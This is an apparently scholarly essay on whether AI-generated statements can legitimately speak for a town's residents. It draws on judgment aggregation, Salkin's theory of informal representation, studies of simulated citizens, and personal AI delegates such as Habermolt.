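Suppose a third of a town's residents think it needs a pool and can afford one, a third think it needs one but can't afford it, and a third think it can afford one but doesn't need it. A model looking for widely shared opinions might write, "The town needs a pool. It can afford one." Two thirds of residents agree with each sentence, but two thirds would reject the statement as a whole. No resident has made a mistake or contradicted herself. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) uses the same three-way split to illustrate what philosophers call the discursive dilemma.

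*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes how this problem arose in the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante*, which concerned a defendant's allegedly coerced confession. The law required the court to reopen the trial if the confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. A majority of the justices accepted each condition, but a majority also rejected the conclusion that the trial had to be reopened.

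A group in this position can let its majority views on the reasons settle the conclusion, or it can vote on the conclusion directly. Pettit argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that anyone who wants citizens to decide by reasoning together must choose between these. If the town went by the reasons, it would get a pool that most people oppose. If it voted on the conclusion, it would reject the pool, and the office could truthfully write "we don't want a pool". But if the council asked why not, the office could give no reason that most residents share.

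A cleverer way of counting doesn't get round this. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure meeting some modest conditions can reliably turn consistent individual views into a consistent group view. Dietrich and List's newer theorem extends the result to many questions with numerical answers. It applies whenever three or more questions constrain one another, and it shows that no rule can do all of the following:

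- accept any combination of consistent individual views;
- always produce a consistent result;
- treat everyone equally;
- favour neither side because of what it believes, when the group splits between two complete sets of views;
- settle each question using only people's answers to that question;
- keep the same result when somebody comes round to it.

Dietrich and List think the last two conditions are the easiest to question. One of them makes the town's view on building a pool depend only on what people say about building it, even though their views on need and cost are obviously relevant. A rule that drops this condition can pick the most common whole set of views. In the town, that gives a three-way tie. If one more person joined any of the camps, that camp's opinions would become the town's with the support of just over a third of the people.

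Dropping the condition also rewards dishonesty. Suppose the town votes on each reason separately and builds the pool if both win a majority. Residents who think the town needs a pool but can't afford one will then get a pool they oppose. If more than half of them falsely say the town doesn't need one, the claim that it does loses its majority and the pool isn't built.

Language models may pick up the same problem in training. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022) reports an experiment with small models trained on texts by simulated authors, each of whom held consistent beliefs. The models' confidence in a sentence roughly followed the share of authors who believed it, so the models contradicted themselves about as much as a vote among the authors would have. Further training on text the models had generated made them more coherent by changing their beliefs,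 which had started out close to the authors' vote shares. Whether learning from many authors in this way explains contradictions in large commercial models is an open question.

Real towns may often avoid the dilemma. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that it doesn't arise when people's views line up along a single dimension, as they probably do on plenty of local issues. A defender of matching can also fairly reply that the office didn't have to write an argument, since the table above matches the town perfectly and contains no contradiction. But the table is a report about the residents, and the council had asked for something the town could say as "we".

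### What preferences are evidence of

Two residents tick "keep the street open to cars". One drives his mother, who uses a wheelchair, to the pharmacy, and the other thinks pedestrian streets are a fad. If the council offers to exempt cars carrying disabled passengers, the first may well change his answer and the second won't. A simulation that has matched only their original answers can't tell the two men apart.

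In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the common assumption that making AI systems act in line with human values means satisfying people's preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people construct it from values and reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a three-step model of this process, in which a person judges the options by separate standards, such as safety and convenience, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then chooses. Sometimes she can't weigh them. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If a survey requires her to choose anyway, her answer will look like any other preference.

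People's preferences also adapt to what they think is available, and their answers depend on the exact question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a case where most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. That answer doesn't show whether those users think such a model should exist once they consider the writers. In the town, "would you like to park outside the shops?" and "should people be able to park outside the shops?" could easily produce different majorities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reported preferences are information about what matters to people, and that a system shouldn't treat those preferences as the final target.

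*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a list of rankings makes reasoned disagreement look like a difference in taste. One group ranks free speech above content moderation because it thinks open debate helps people find the truth. Another ranks them the other way round because it puts human dignity and safety first. The two groups could argue about this and might persuade each other. Someone who has only their rankings can do little except settle on a position halfway between them.

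The worry is who gets to say what people really care about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political scientists fell back on expressed preferences partly because they had no agreed account of people's interests that they could measure. Edelman and colleagues criticise preferences because any attempt to clean them up, for instance by ignoring choices made under addiction, brings in an outside judgement about which preferences are sound. But any replacement would need similar judgements, and in practice the operator would make many of them. Edelman and colleagues also admit that their own proposal, thick models of value, is still mostly theoretical.

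Developers have mostly been cautious. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that they usually score AI representatives as delegates, by how well they reproduce people's stated choices, rather than as trustees who act in people's best interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are happy to trade one value off against another. For the street, their argument is a good reason to ask residents why they want what they want, but a much weaker reason to let the office overrule their answers. Residents should be able to correct any motive the office attributes to them.

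### Opinions that form in company

The residents may also not have settled opinions before anyone tries to represent them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that people form their political preferences with their families and in the groups they join, often while trying to get something done, and rarely by looking inward. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they describe a "public" as people who recognise that they share a problem and act on it together. The members' opinions shape the group's position and are changed by it.

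Farrell and Han's best example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes Islamic centres, churches, child-care providers, rural white workers and Black barbershops. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. The progressive Christians in ISAIAH were furious, while the Muslim coalition, the barbershops and part of the rural base supported the decision. An accurate poll that week would have suggested that the organisation was about to fall apart. But its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday, and its leaders were used to bargaining with each other. After difficult discussions they decided to stay together, and the following year they helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state Senate with a one-vote majority. On Farrell and Han's account, the members had no common position to report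 until they had worked one out.

Much of the software is based on a different picture of agreement. Connor (2026) studied how the developers of the voting platform Polis talk about their work, and argues that they have turned consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that a computer finds. Farrell and Han don't reject such tools, and think the Habermas Machine might help a group like ISAIAH find common purpose. They also concede that ISAIAH is unusual and that organised publics can do terrible harm, as when civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. Another difficulty is that many people don't belong to any such group, and a coalition may not know about residents who never go to meetings but would be counted in a poll.

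In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (September 2026), Jang, Min and colleagues tested whether six language models could also simulate citizens arguing with one another. Even before any discussion, the simulated Koreans' answers matched national surveys poorly, much as those of Pew's digital twins had in the United States. The researchers then put the simulated citizens into groups of six, with three on each side of a question, for three rounds of debate.

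Much of the apparent persuasion in Jang and colleagues' debates didn't require other participants. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, between 35% and 50% of the participants changed sides, and two other models acting as judges found that speakers responded to each other more as the rounds went on. But when Jang and colleagues ran the same participants in "sealed monologues", where each one had access only to its own earlier contributions, the groups ended up in nearly the same place on average as in the debates with five of the six models.

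Jang and colleagues also compared the simulation with a real panel of South Korean citizens, which considered in 2017 whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors. They based 498 simulated citizens on survey records collected at the start of the panel, giving each one a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

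| Stage | Real panel | Simulated citizens, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After reading about both sides | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |
| After monologues instead of discussion | – | 27.9 to 48.6 |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, but the simulated panel ended with a majority for stopping with all six models. Every model could still state the real result correctly when asked directly. The simulated citizens also responded strangely to arguments. They were less likely to change sides when an argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. When it was labelled as their own earlier contribution, 81% to 93% of them switched.

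The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage. The real session lasted three days and had expert speakers and moderators, whereas the simulated citizens read short summaries, and Jang and colleagues ran the models with their reasoning modes off. The real panel doesn't give Farrell and Han much direct support either, since its total hardly moved during those three days. That total could hide people who changed sides in opposite directions, and it leaves out the undecided. The organisers didn't release individual records from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues couldn't check. They suggest using simulated debates to find arguments for real people to consider, which seems sensible, though they haven't tested how well this works.

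### The case for matching

Matching opinions treats people equally, which organised politics often fails to do. If two residents swapped opinions, the totals would stay the same, so the owner of the biggest shop counts for no more than a tenant who arrived last month. Dietrich and List call this anonymity and regard it as one of the hardest conditions to give up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that equal weight isn't always fair, and that the people most exposed to a harm should sometimes count for more, partly because they tend to know more about it. On the main street, that might mean giving more weight to wheelchair users. This is reasonable, but someone then has to decide who is most exposed and by how much, and every group in town will have a case for extra weight.

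A match is also easy to check against a survey. It would be much harder to establish whether the office had served the town's best interests, and people might still disagree about that ten years after the street closed.

This matters most when a spokesperson invents a mandate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Michael Saward thinks that representatives portray a group in a certain way, rather than simply finding one with ready-made interests, and that an audience accepts or rejects the portrayal. If so, a confident speaker can make up a lot. The chair of the residents' association can tell the council that "this town will never accept closure", and the councillors may well believe her. If they have the figures, they can answer that 600 of the 1,000 adults want at least some closure. They could use the same figures to challenge a coalition leader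 who has stopped consulting its members, or an office that claims to know what residents would want if they thought harder.

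## How a speaker comes to count as a group's spokesperson

A speaker can become a group's spokesperson because the group gives her the job or because people treat her as its spokesperson. At a council meeting, for example, councillors may listen to the chair of the residents' association as the town's voice, and to the man who speaks after her as one annoyed driver. Figures can show that the chair is wrong about what the town will accept, but they don't explain why the councillors hear the two speakers differently.

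### Recognition by an audience

When treatment alone makes someone a spokesperson, Wendy Salkin calls it audience conferral. It involves no election or other regular procedure. Greta Thunberg is an informal representative in this sense when she addresses the United Nations. So is a neighbour who goes to a council meeting to make a personal complaint, if the councillors hear it as the complaint of the whole street. Salkin lists four things an audience can do to confer the role:

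- **Ascription:** it treats the speaker's words as if the group or its members had said them.
- **Credibility:** it treats the speaker as a good source on what the members value or want.
- **Reliance on testimony:** it uses what the speaker tells it to work out what they want.
- **Invitation:** it asks the speaker to stand in for the group where the group's interests are at stake.

Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, applies this idea to Booker T. Washington, the Black educator who spoke at an exposition in Atlanta in 1895. Black Americans had not elected him to anything. Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced him to the mixed audience as a representative of Black enterprise and civilisation. Washington then said that the wisest Black people thought it folly to agitate for social equality, and he pledged his race's patient help to white Southerners. Presidents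 Roosevelt and Taft later asked him for advice on race relations. Even W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought Washington had conceded far too much, called him the one recognised spokesman of ten million people. Washington claimed to convey the feelings of the Black masses, but in Salkin's view his audiences gave him the role of spokesman, which nobody can give himself.

An audience can also confer the role by mistake. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* gives the hypothetical example of Ambor, a student who grew up in Jamaica and now attends an American university. When a seminar turns to growing up Black in the United States, her 14 white classmates all look at her, although they know where she is from. They are wrong to do so, but she has become a representative for them, whether she likes it or not, because what she says next will shape what they believe about Black American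 students.

*The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* argues that a person can represent a group without belonging to it, knowing anything about it or volunteering. Audiences already have the power to make someone a representative, and a theory that ignored this power would miss much of the influence that people like Ambor and Washington have over how others see a group. Calling someone a representative in this sense describes their influence and leaves open whether anyone should have it.

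A harder problem is that two of the four acts describe how any sensible council treats a good pollster. If believing her figures made her the town's representative, evidential authority and representative standing would be the same thing. Salkin's earlier paper offers a solution by treating the four acts as signs that an audience sincerely takes someone to speak for a group. The more of these signs there are, the more certain this is. Ascription seems to be the strongest sign. The paper also describes how a researcher can gradually move from evidential authority to representative standing. A scholar studies tornado damage in one neighbourhood for years, is invited to speak about it, and eventually finds that audiences take her to speak for the people who live there.

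### Claims that people accept or reject

Andrew Rehfeld's general theory of representation also depends on an audience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it identifies representatives by whether the relevant audience accepts them as such. The theory has to cover both senators and activists. Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* quotes Rehfeld's example that a good concept should explain why Edward Kennedy was the representative of Massachusetts in 1984 and Rehfeld's mother Beverly was not.

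Salkin reads Rehfeld as requiring a representative to accept the position. She drops that requirement, which is why she can count Ambor as a representative. This matters for software because it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to accept a role. She also argues that an audience's usual rules for picking representatives can't settle who represents a group when the audience hasn't applied them. If the council normally hears only from registered associations but today treats a passer-by as speaking for the town, the passer-by is the town's representative to the council today.

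Michael Saward's theory begins with the claim to represent. As Fossen sets it out, someone claims to an audience that a subject stands for an object. The object is a picture of the group, and Saward calls the actual people the referent. In the town's case, the office that publishes the statement makes the claim, and the councillors are the audience. The object is a picture of a population that wants a livelier street and is ready to compromise. The referent is the 1,000 adults, who may or may not recognise themselves in that picture.

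Fossen thinks Saward conflates two meanings of "represent". A lawyer represents her client before the court, meaning that she acts for him. In her closing speech she also represents him as an innocent bystander, meaning that she portrays him as one. Every generated "we" statement portrays the town as something, but even an excellent portrayal doesn't settle whether anyone acts for the town by publishing it.

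Saward leaves the final judgment of legitimacy to the people represented. He requires enough acceptance by the appropriate constituencies, under reasonable conditions for judging, so the councillors' approval wouldn't be enough. Critics object that if representatives help to form people's preferences, those preferences can't serve as an independent check on what the representatives do. This worry applies to fluent, widely distributed text, because residents who read that "we" support weekend closure may come to support it, and a later survey would then measure the statement's own effect. Lisa Disch, a political theorist who defends this approach, suggests examining the conditions in which people form their preferences, including who gets to make claims and what opportunity others have to answer them.

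### When a newspaper prints "residents want"

Salkin developed her theory for human speakers. Extending it to generated text has the uncomfortable implication that a text can become a group's spokesperson without anyone deciding to make it one. Suppose a model generates a statement on a town's behalf, and the local newspaper ascribes it to the residents by reporting it under the headline "Residents back weekend closure". A councillor who thinks the system is good at stating residents' views treats it as credible, and another relies on the statement to explain to colleagues what residents want. When the council lists the statement on its agenda under "views of residents", in the slot where a resident would usually speak, it does something very like inviting a spokesperson.

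Extending Salkin's definition to a language model has a weak point, because the definition covers individuals and groups, and a model is not obviously either. A more cautious reading treats the town office as the representative and the model as something like its ghostwriter. Either way, the effect on the council is much the same. The statement shapes what the councillors believe about the residents because they take it as the residents' own.

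Repetition adds to this effect. A second newspaper may quote the statement only because the first one did. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* calls this derivative uptake and warns that it can repeat an earlier audience's error. It can also keep new representatives from emerging, because people go on consulting the established one.

An audience can also be manipulated into treating someone as a group's spokesperson. In January 1956, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, were boycotting the city's segregated buses, and Martin Luther King Jr. was negotiating for them. The mayor met three little-known Black ministers who didn't belong to the organisation running the boycott, and then announced a settlement. The *Montgomery Advertiser* knowingly helped by reporting that "prominent" ministers had agreed to keep separate seats for white and Black passengers, and the wire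 services spread the story. On Salkin's account, the mayor hadn't made the ministers representatives, because he didn't sincerely believe they spoke for anyone, but he was trying to get other people to believe it. A language model's operator could do the same by publishing a convenient statement it doesn't believe and relying on the press to spread it, without having to find people to present as representatives.

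### Votes, lotteries and empty buses

Authorisation differs from recognition because the group has to grant it knowingly. In an election, voters give a particular person a job, usually for a fixed period. Nobody in the town has voted for a model, but the residents elected the council, and the council could instruct the town office to produce a statement on their behalf. The office's authority would then be indirect and limited to what the council instructed, so permission to summarise letters would not allow it to negotiate.

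Some theorists regard selection by lot as another form of authorisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly, a body of ordinary citizens asked to assess the province's electoral system and design a new one. The political theorist Mark Warren uses it as an example of citizens who represent other citizens. The public doesn't choose who is selected, but it or a government it elected can choose the procedure, which can give nearly everyone an equal chance of an invitation. The selected group should also resemble society. A simulated panel can at best copy that resemblance, without giving any of the town's residents a chance to serve.

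Groups without such a procedure can still authorise people informally. Salkin's example is the start of the Montgomery bus boycott. On Friday 2 December 1955, King and two others decided to propose it. They called a meeting of between 40 and 70 community leaders. The meeting was so contentious that only about 20 stayed to the end, but they agreed to the plan. At least 200 volunteers delivered leaflets, and the city's Black taxi companies offered their support. The organisers hoped that 60% of Black passengers would stay off the buses on Monday morning, and almost all of them did. That evening, 3,000 to 4,000 people who couldn't fit into the church listened outside over loudspeakers.

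In Salkin's view, by staying off the buses and gathering in a crowd, the community authorised King to go on representing it. It may also have ratified what the three men had decided on Friday, before they had the right to commit anyone. She adds that this is much more support than a representative could reasonably need. Silence is much weaker evidence of support, because people who don't object may approve or may be used to being ignored. If the town office publishes its statement and hears nothing for two weeks, it shouldn't conclude that the residents have ratified the statement, least of all those who never heard about it.

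Authorisation gives a spokesperson more discretion over what to say and how to say it, so she needn't check every sentence with the group. If she makes a commitment on its behalf, she may in some cases criticise members who don't follow through.

Concessions also require authorisation, which is a particular problem for common-ground statements because they consist largely of concessions. "We would support closing it to cars at weekends" gives up weekday closure on behalf of 400 people and weekend driving on behalf of another 400. If neither side authorised this, neither has conceded anything, and both are free to keep asking for what they want, though in practice it may be too late to get it. Du Bois complained that white Americans were only too ready to answer Washington's modest requests with "If that is all you and your race ask, take it." Salkin compares this to anchoring, the tendency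 of an opening position to limit everything that follows. A councillor could tell the campaigners for full closure that the town has already settled for weekends, and they would lose their bargaining position because of a statement whose publisher had no right to bargain for them.

### Whom people would choose

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, showed 1,151 people in the UK pairs of invented candidates for a citizens' assembly and asked which would represent them better. Each profile gave the candidate's gender, age group, ethnicity, education, disability status, region and type of area. Profiles for a general-purpose assembly also gave the party the candidate supported, and those for a climate assembly gave how concerned the candidate was about climate change. The researchers randomised the profiles so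 that a candidate usually had an even chance of matching the respondent on each trait, which let them isolate the effect of a mismatch.

Party mattered most for the general assembly and climate concern for the climate assembly. When a second survey showed 576 people both traits, party mattered most and climate concern second, ahead of every demographic trait. But in the general task, respondents under 30 still chose candidates from other age groups about 21 percentage points less often than candidates from their own. Women chose candidates of another gender 12 points less often, compared with 5 points for men. The researchers treat these subgroup results as exploratory.

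This is fairly good news for preference matching. Respondents cared most about political agreement, even though the question asked them to look for someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns. Other traits mattered too. Party alone predicted 63% of choices in the general task, while the best model, which used all the traits, predicted 74%. In the second survey, Kalayci and colleagues also asked what other attributes would help. Of the 261 people who wrote something, 27 mentioned qualities such as listening, openness and fairness, which was the most common theme. One participant in the first survey wanted to know how and why a representative thinks and decides. Residents can judge little of this from a finished statement, however well it matches their opinions.

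The researchers then used the first 1,151 respondents to test whether an assembly that looks like the public will also think like it. They drew 250 panels of 40 people for each of several sets of quotas, and compared each panel's mix of climate concern with that of the whole pool. The table converts their measure of the mismatch into the number of seats that would have to go to someone with a different level of concern to match the pool.

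| How the panel was drawn | Average number of seats out of 40 that would have to change |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.8 |
| With quotas for seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
| With quotas for those traits and party | 3.6 |
| With quotas for those traits, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas didn't improve the match on climate concern, and adding party barely helped. So an operator who builds simulated residents to match the census has little reason to expect a good match on traffic. The same is true of a town that recruits a real panel without asking about cars.

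These results come from respondents judging profiles of imaginary people, and choosing the better of two profiles doesn't authorise anyone to speak for a group. Kalayci and colleagues also caution that predicting such choices doesn't measure democratic legitimacy.

### Testing the town's statement

Salkin thinks an audience should confer the role of spokesperson on someone only after concluding that it's reasonable to believe the speaker knows enough, that the speaker is willing, that the group has authorised or would authorise the speaker, and that any presumption against conferring the role has been answered. These conditions are hard to meet even for people, and the town's statement meets some of them less well than others.

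Whether the statement gives the councillors knowledge of residents' views depends on where it came from. If the model worked from letters, the councillors would need to know who wrote them and whether the statement reflects them fairly. If it worked from simulated residents, Pew's average error of 12 points is a good reason for doubt unless someone has checked this simulation against the town. A newspaper quoting the statement doesn't add evidence that it is accurate.

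Salkin includes a willingness condition to avoid burdening reluctant people. The condition doesn't clearly apply to a model, but it applies well to the people around the model. The town office may have meant only to summarise its post, and a resident who wrote about her own parking space may not have wanted to help speak for her neighbours.

**Authorisation.** To establish that the residents "would authorise" the model to speak for them, the office would do better to ask them, or to show that a body they elected gave the office this particular task, than to ask the model whether they would approve. The model's answer would be only as reliable as its knowledge of the residents, which is in doubt. The town's statement most likely fails this condition, because it has no authorisation beyond the office's ordinary duty to run a consultation.

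Salkin's main example is the habit, among members of dominant groups, of assuming that any member of a subordinated group can speak for the whole group. When that habit comes from not seeing those people as individuals, an audience should presume that it ought not to treat the person as a representative. A similar presumption seems right when a model speaks for disabled residents or for the town's Black residents, since simulated members of a group tend to be far more alike than real ones. An operator could try to rebut the presumption by showing how much disagreement the statement preserves, but a single paragraph written as "we" is unlikely to preserve much.

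If the statement fails the test, the councillors can still read it as a report and give it the weight its evidence deserves. But they shouldn't answer it as though the town had made it.

### Who owes the residents anything

Salkin holds that influence brings duties even to people who never wanted it, and focuses on those who speak for oppressed or marginalised groups, which a careless spokesperson can harm most. "Democracy within" duties require a spokesperson to consult the group's members, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate dissent. "Justice without" duties require her to use her position against the injustices the group faces. If the two conflict, Salkin generally gives priority to democracy within. So a town office shouldn't quietly slant wheelchair users' statement in favour of closure, even if it is convinced that closure would help them.

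A model can produce a sentence that invites criticism, but it can't owe anyone a consultation in any ordinary sense, and there would be little point in blaming it for failing to hold one. These duties fall most obviously on the operator, which chose the model, wrote the instructions and decided to publish. "The model wrote it" is no better an excuse than an official's claim that her speechwriter did. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* also holds that people who benefit from the role have less ground for refusing its duties. This would apply to a firm that sells such statements, or to a council that uses one to get a decision through with less trouble.

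The case is less clear for an office that published an honest summary of some letters, which a newspaper then ran under the headline "Residents back weekend closure". The office has become a spokesperson by accident. Salkin allows people in this position to refuse duties that would demean or overburden them, but writing to the newspaper to explain that the text summarises some letters would not demean or overburden the office. The denial wouldn't end the office's role by itself, because the role lasts until the audience stops treating the statement as the town's.

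Sometimes no operator has set out to speak for anyone. A councillor who wonders during a meeting what residents think of pedestrian streets might ask a chatbot and repeat its answer to her colleagues. Most of the responsibility seems to lie with the councillor, who was the chatbot's audience and then passed on its answer as the residents' opinion. Salkin asks audiences to notice when they give someone the role of spokesperson and to consider whether they may. She usually excuses those who don't realise they are doing it, but they can still be at fault for never having thought about it. That excuse will weaken as councils get used to generated text.

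### What the residents could object to

Salkin sorts the complaints that represented people can make into complaints about content, procedure and power. The most familiar complaint about content is that the speaker has misdescribed the group. In 2015, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented himself as an emissary of the entire Jewish people and condemned the planned nuclear deal with Iran. Salkin quotes an essayist who objected that 52% of American Jews supported President Obama's diplomacy. Matching the group's views more closely would answer this kind of complaint. Content complaints can also concern a statement's bad consequences or what it expresses about people. Accurate figures wouldn't satisfy a resident who says that the town's statement makes disabled people sound like an obstacle to a nice street.

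Procedural complaints include partiality and failure to consult. Salkin's example of partiality is the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the civil rights organisation King led. Its founders concentrated on voting and dignified treatment in public places, although many Black Southerners were sharecroppers who could hardly afford the bus fare. The town's statement might be partial because shopkeepers wrote half the letters and so supplied half its content. A resident could also object that nobody consulted her, even if the statement gives her opinion exactly.

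Complaints about power are the hardest for an operator to answer. Linda Alcoff's question of whether anyone should speak for less privileged people is largely about power. Salkin cites Alcoff for two dangers. A spokesperson may draw attention to herself and away from the people she speaks for, and someone who means to defend an oppressed group may end up oppressing it too. A press release praising the town's new consultation system could easily have the first effect. Salkin adds two more dangers, concessions (discussed above) and displacement. Her example of displacement is the singer Bono, who campaigned on HIV/AIDS in Africa. The journalist George Monbiot complained that world leaders treated Bono as the representative of the poor and so didn't invite the poor to speak.

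Improving the model's accuracy doesn't prevent its statement from replacing a public hearing, and could make that more likely. The better the council thinks the statement is, the less reason it has to hold a hearing. Residents who would have spoken there lose the chance to surprise the councillors, change their own minds or bargain with each other. They could reasonably object to this even if the statement were entirely true.

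### Groups that nobody else speaks for

Despite these objections, Salkin rejects the rule that nobody should speak for a group without its authorisation, because it would harm people whom elected politicians ignore. Salkin's example is registered sex offenders in the United States, whom residency restrictions can leave with almost nowhere to live. Lawyers and scholars have questioned whether the restrictions are necessary or legal, but few legislators will take up the issue because, as one registrant put it, nobody wants to "risk being called a pedophile-lover". Advocacy groups and the documentary maker Louis Theroux have spoken for these people without standing for election. Informal representatives can also help people discover shared interests, as labour organisers have long done.

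A spokesperson doesn't always have to belong to the group. Salkin allows outsiders to speak for a group when it would benefit and its own members can't speak for it, or would be unwise to. For example, members may have no access to a meeting, or an audience may be likely to dismiss what they say. Speaking might also expose them to serious harm, or the task might always fall on the same few people.

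Generated statements could be useful in some of these cases. Suppose several people who clean the town's shops at night live there without legal papers. None of them can safely explain at a hearing that they need to park near work at four in the morning. An organisation they trust could interview them in confidence, use a model to draft a statement that identifies nobody, and read the draft back to them before sending it. The one wheelchair user whom the council consults about everything might also welcome a statement that explains the problems with kerbs, so that she doesn't have to do it again.

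The same people have the most to lose if the text is wrong, because they can't easily correct it in public. The duties Salkin sets out are strictest where a group depends on a single spokesperson, and somewhat looser where it has other ways of being heard. A group can have any number of informal representatives, though in practice an audience will listen to only a few. In the cleaners' case, the organisation would do well to present its statement as what these particular workers said, and ask the council for a private meeting with any who are willing.

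## AI delegates that speak for one person each

The organisation that helps the night cleaners would read its draft back to them before sending it. A town could seek this kind of permission from every resident by giving each one a personal AI delegate. Residents tell their delegates what they want, the delegates argue about the main street or vote on it, and a rule combines the results. Each delegate needs permission from only one person, who can give it or refuse.

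### From digital twins to one bot per citizen

In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo answers questions about a version of this idea that he first proposed in 2018. Each citizen would have a "digital twin" that predicted how she would vote on every bill before parliament. She would supply data voluntarily, correct the twin's mistakes, and choose its prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. Hidalgo wanted unofficial, non-binding trials, partly because he thought the technology wasn't ready, given that his Alexa couldn't understand song requests in Spanish.

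His practical reason for not simply letting people vote online was that few of them do. Madrid let residents help decide how to spend 30 million euros in one round of a city programme, but few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. People lacked time and attention, which a better voting website would not give them.

Language models made the prediction step easier to test. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo used policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Their models predicted people's choices on proposals left out of training more accurately than a rule that assumes voters support everything their candidate proposes. That rule is a weak baseline, but elections make the same assumption when they count a vote for a candidate as a vote for the whole programme.

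Lavi's proposal of one bot per citizen goes further than Hidalgo's trials because the bots' votes would make law. Owners would decide how much freedom to give their bots and when to step in. Lavi worries most that the people with enough power to set up such a system would have to hand that power over to it.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judge a delegate by whether the group reaches the same outcome with it as with its owner. They argue that a delegate needn't copy its owner's every word, because much of the wording makes no difference to the outcome, but that copying each reply fairly well may not be enough, because small errors can build up over several rounds of discussion. Comparing outcomes makes sense for the groups of three to five people they studied. It would be far too easy a test in a vote among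 1,000 residents, where a delegate could vote against its owner every time and still pass because one vote hardly ever changes the result.

### How Habermolt works

Habermolt, the public website that Low and colleagues run, is a small working version of the idea. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

When a user sends her agent to a particular discussion, it first interviews her on that topic. Otherwise, the agent chooses discussions itself and writes her opinion from its memory of earlier interviews. Low and colleagues call this second mode autonomous participation, and it lets the system grow because it takes none of her time.

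The agents also write the candidate statements for the group's position. Each agent has access to all the opinions in a discussion and can add a statement if an important position seems to be missing. It then ranks all the candidates. The website combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time and picks the one that beats all the others. If there isn't one, the method compares chains of these pairwise wins. If the town used this method, and the residents at each end preferred weekend closure to the opposite extreme, 600 of the 1,000 rankings would put weekend closure above full closure and 600 would put it above no closure. Weekend closure would win, as it does under the median rule.

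Discussions have no fixed end, so new statements can arrive after an agent has submitted its ranking. The website then puts the new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next check in. During that time, neither the user nor her agent has chosen that statement's position in her ranking.

She can read and edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement her agent proposed. The website recalculates the winner after each edit. Once a week, it also emails her about the recent action by her agent that another model judges most likely to misrepresent her. But she can't trace which part of the memory led to which opinion, so she may have to guess what to change.

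Low and colleagues found that few people used these controls. Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or they may never have checked them. When a user did make a correction, the website couldn't distinguish fixing the agent's mistake from a change of mind. Correcting an agent's memory also didn't change the opinions it had already submitted elsewhere, so owners of the most active agents had the most left to correct.

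The agents' opinions probably needed a lot of correction. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Autonomous opinions averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran on their own software were just as alike. Similarity is only an indirect sign of misrepresentation, and the comparison included just 33 opinions based on topic interviews. Still, the similarity looks much like that among Pew's digital twins, even though these agents had interacted with their owners.

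The quality of the final statements is harder to judge. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one, but they used two language models as judges and did not ask the users which statements they recognised. They concluded that statements the agents recognise as their own tend to be vague, while specific ones lose support. Habermolt's own method did best on recognition with both judges. The judges disagreed about the most specific method, in which a single model writes the statement. Among agents with a clear preference, it beat a plain summary for 26% according to one judge and 87% according to the other.

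### What the owner has agreed to

A shop owner tells her delegate that she wants the main street kept open to cars. The council later asks whether delivery vans should pay a charge, a question she has never considered. Gudiño-Rosero treats accurate prediction of such unseen choices as a requirement for a digital twin to extend a citizen's participation. But even if the delegate correctly predicts that she would oppose the charge, it may not have her permission to say so on her behalf.

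*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) illustrates the difference with an office assistant who orders new furniture without asking. His employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture herself a week later. If she had told him to take care of such things, he would have done nothing wrong, although she might still feel that something was missing because she hadn't made the decision. By the same reasoning, a delegate that accurately predicts what the shop owner would say still needs her instruction before it may say it for her.

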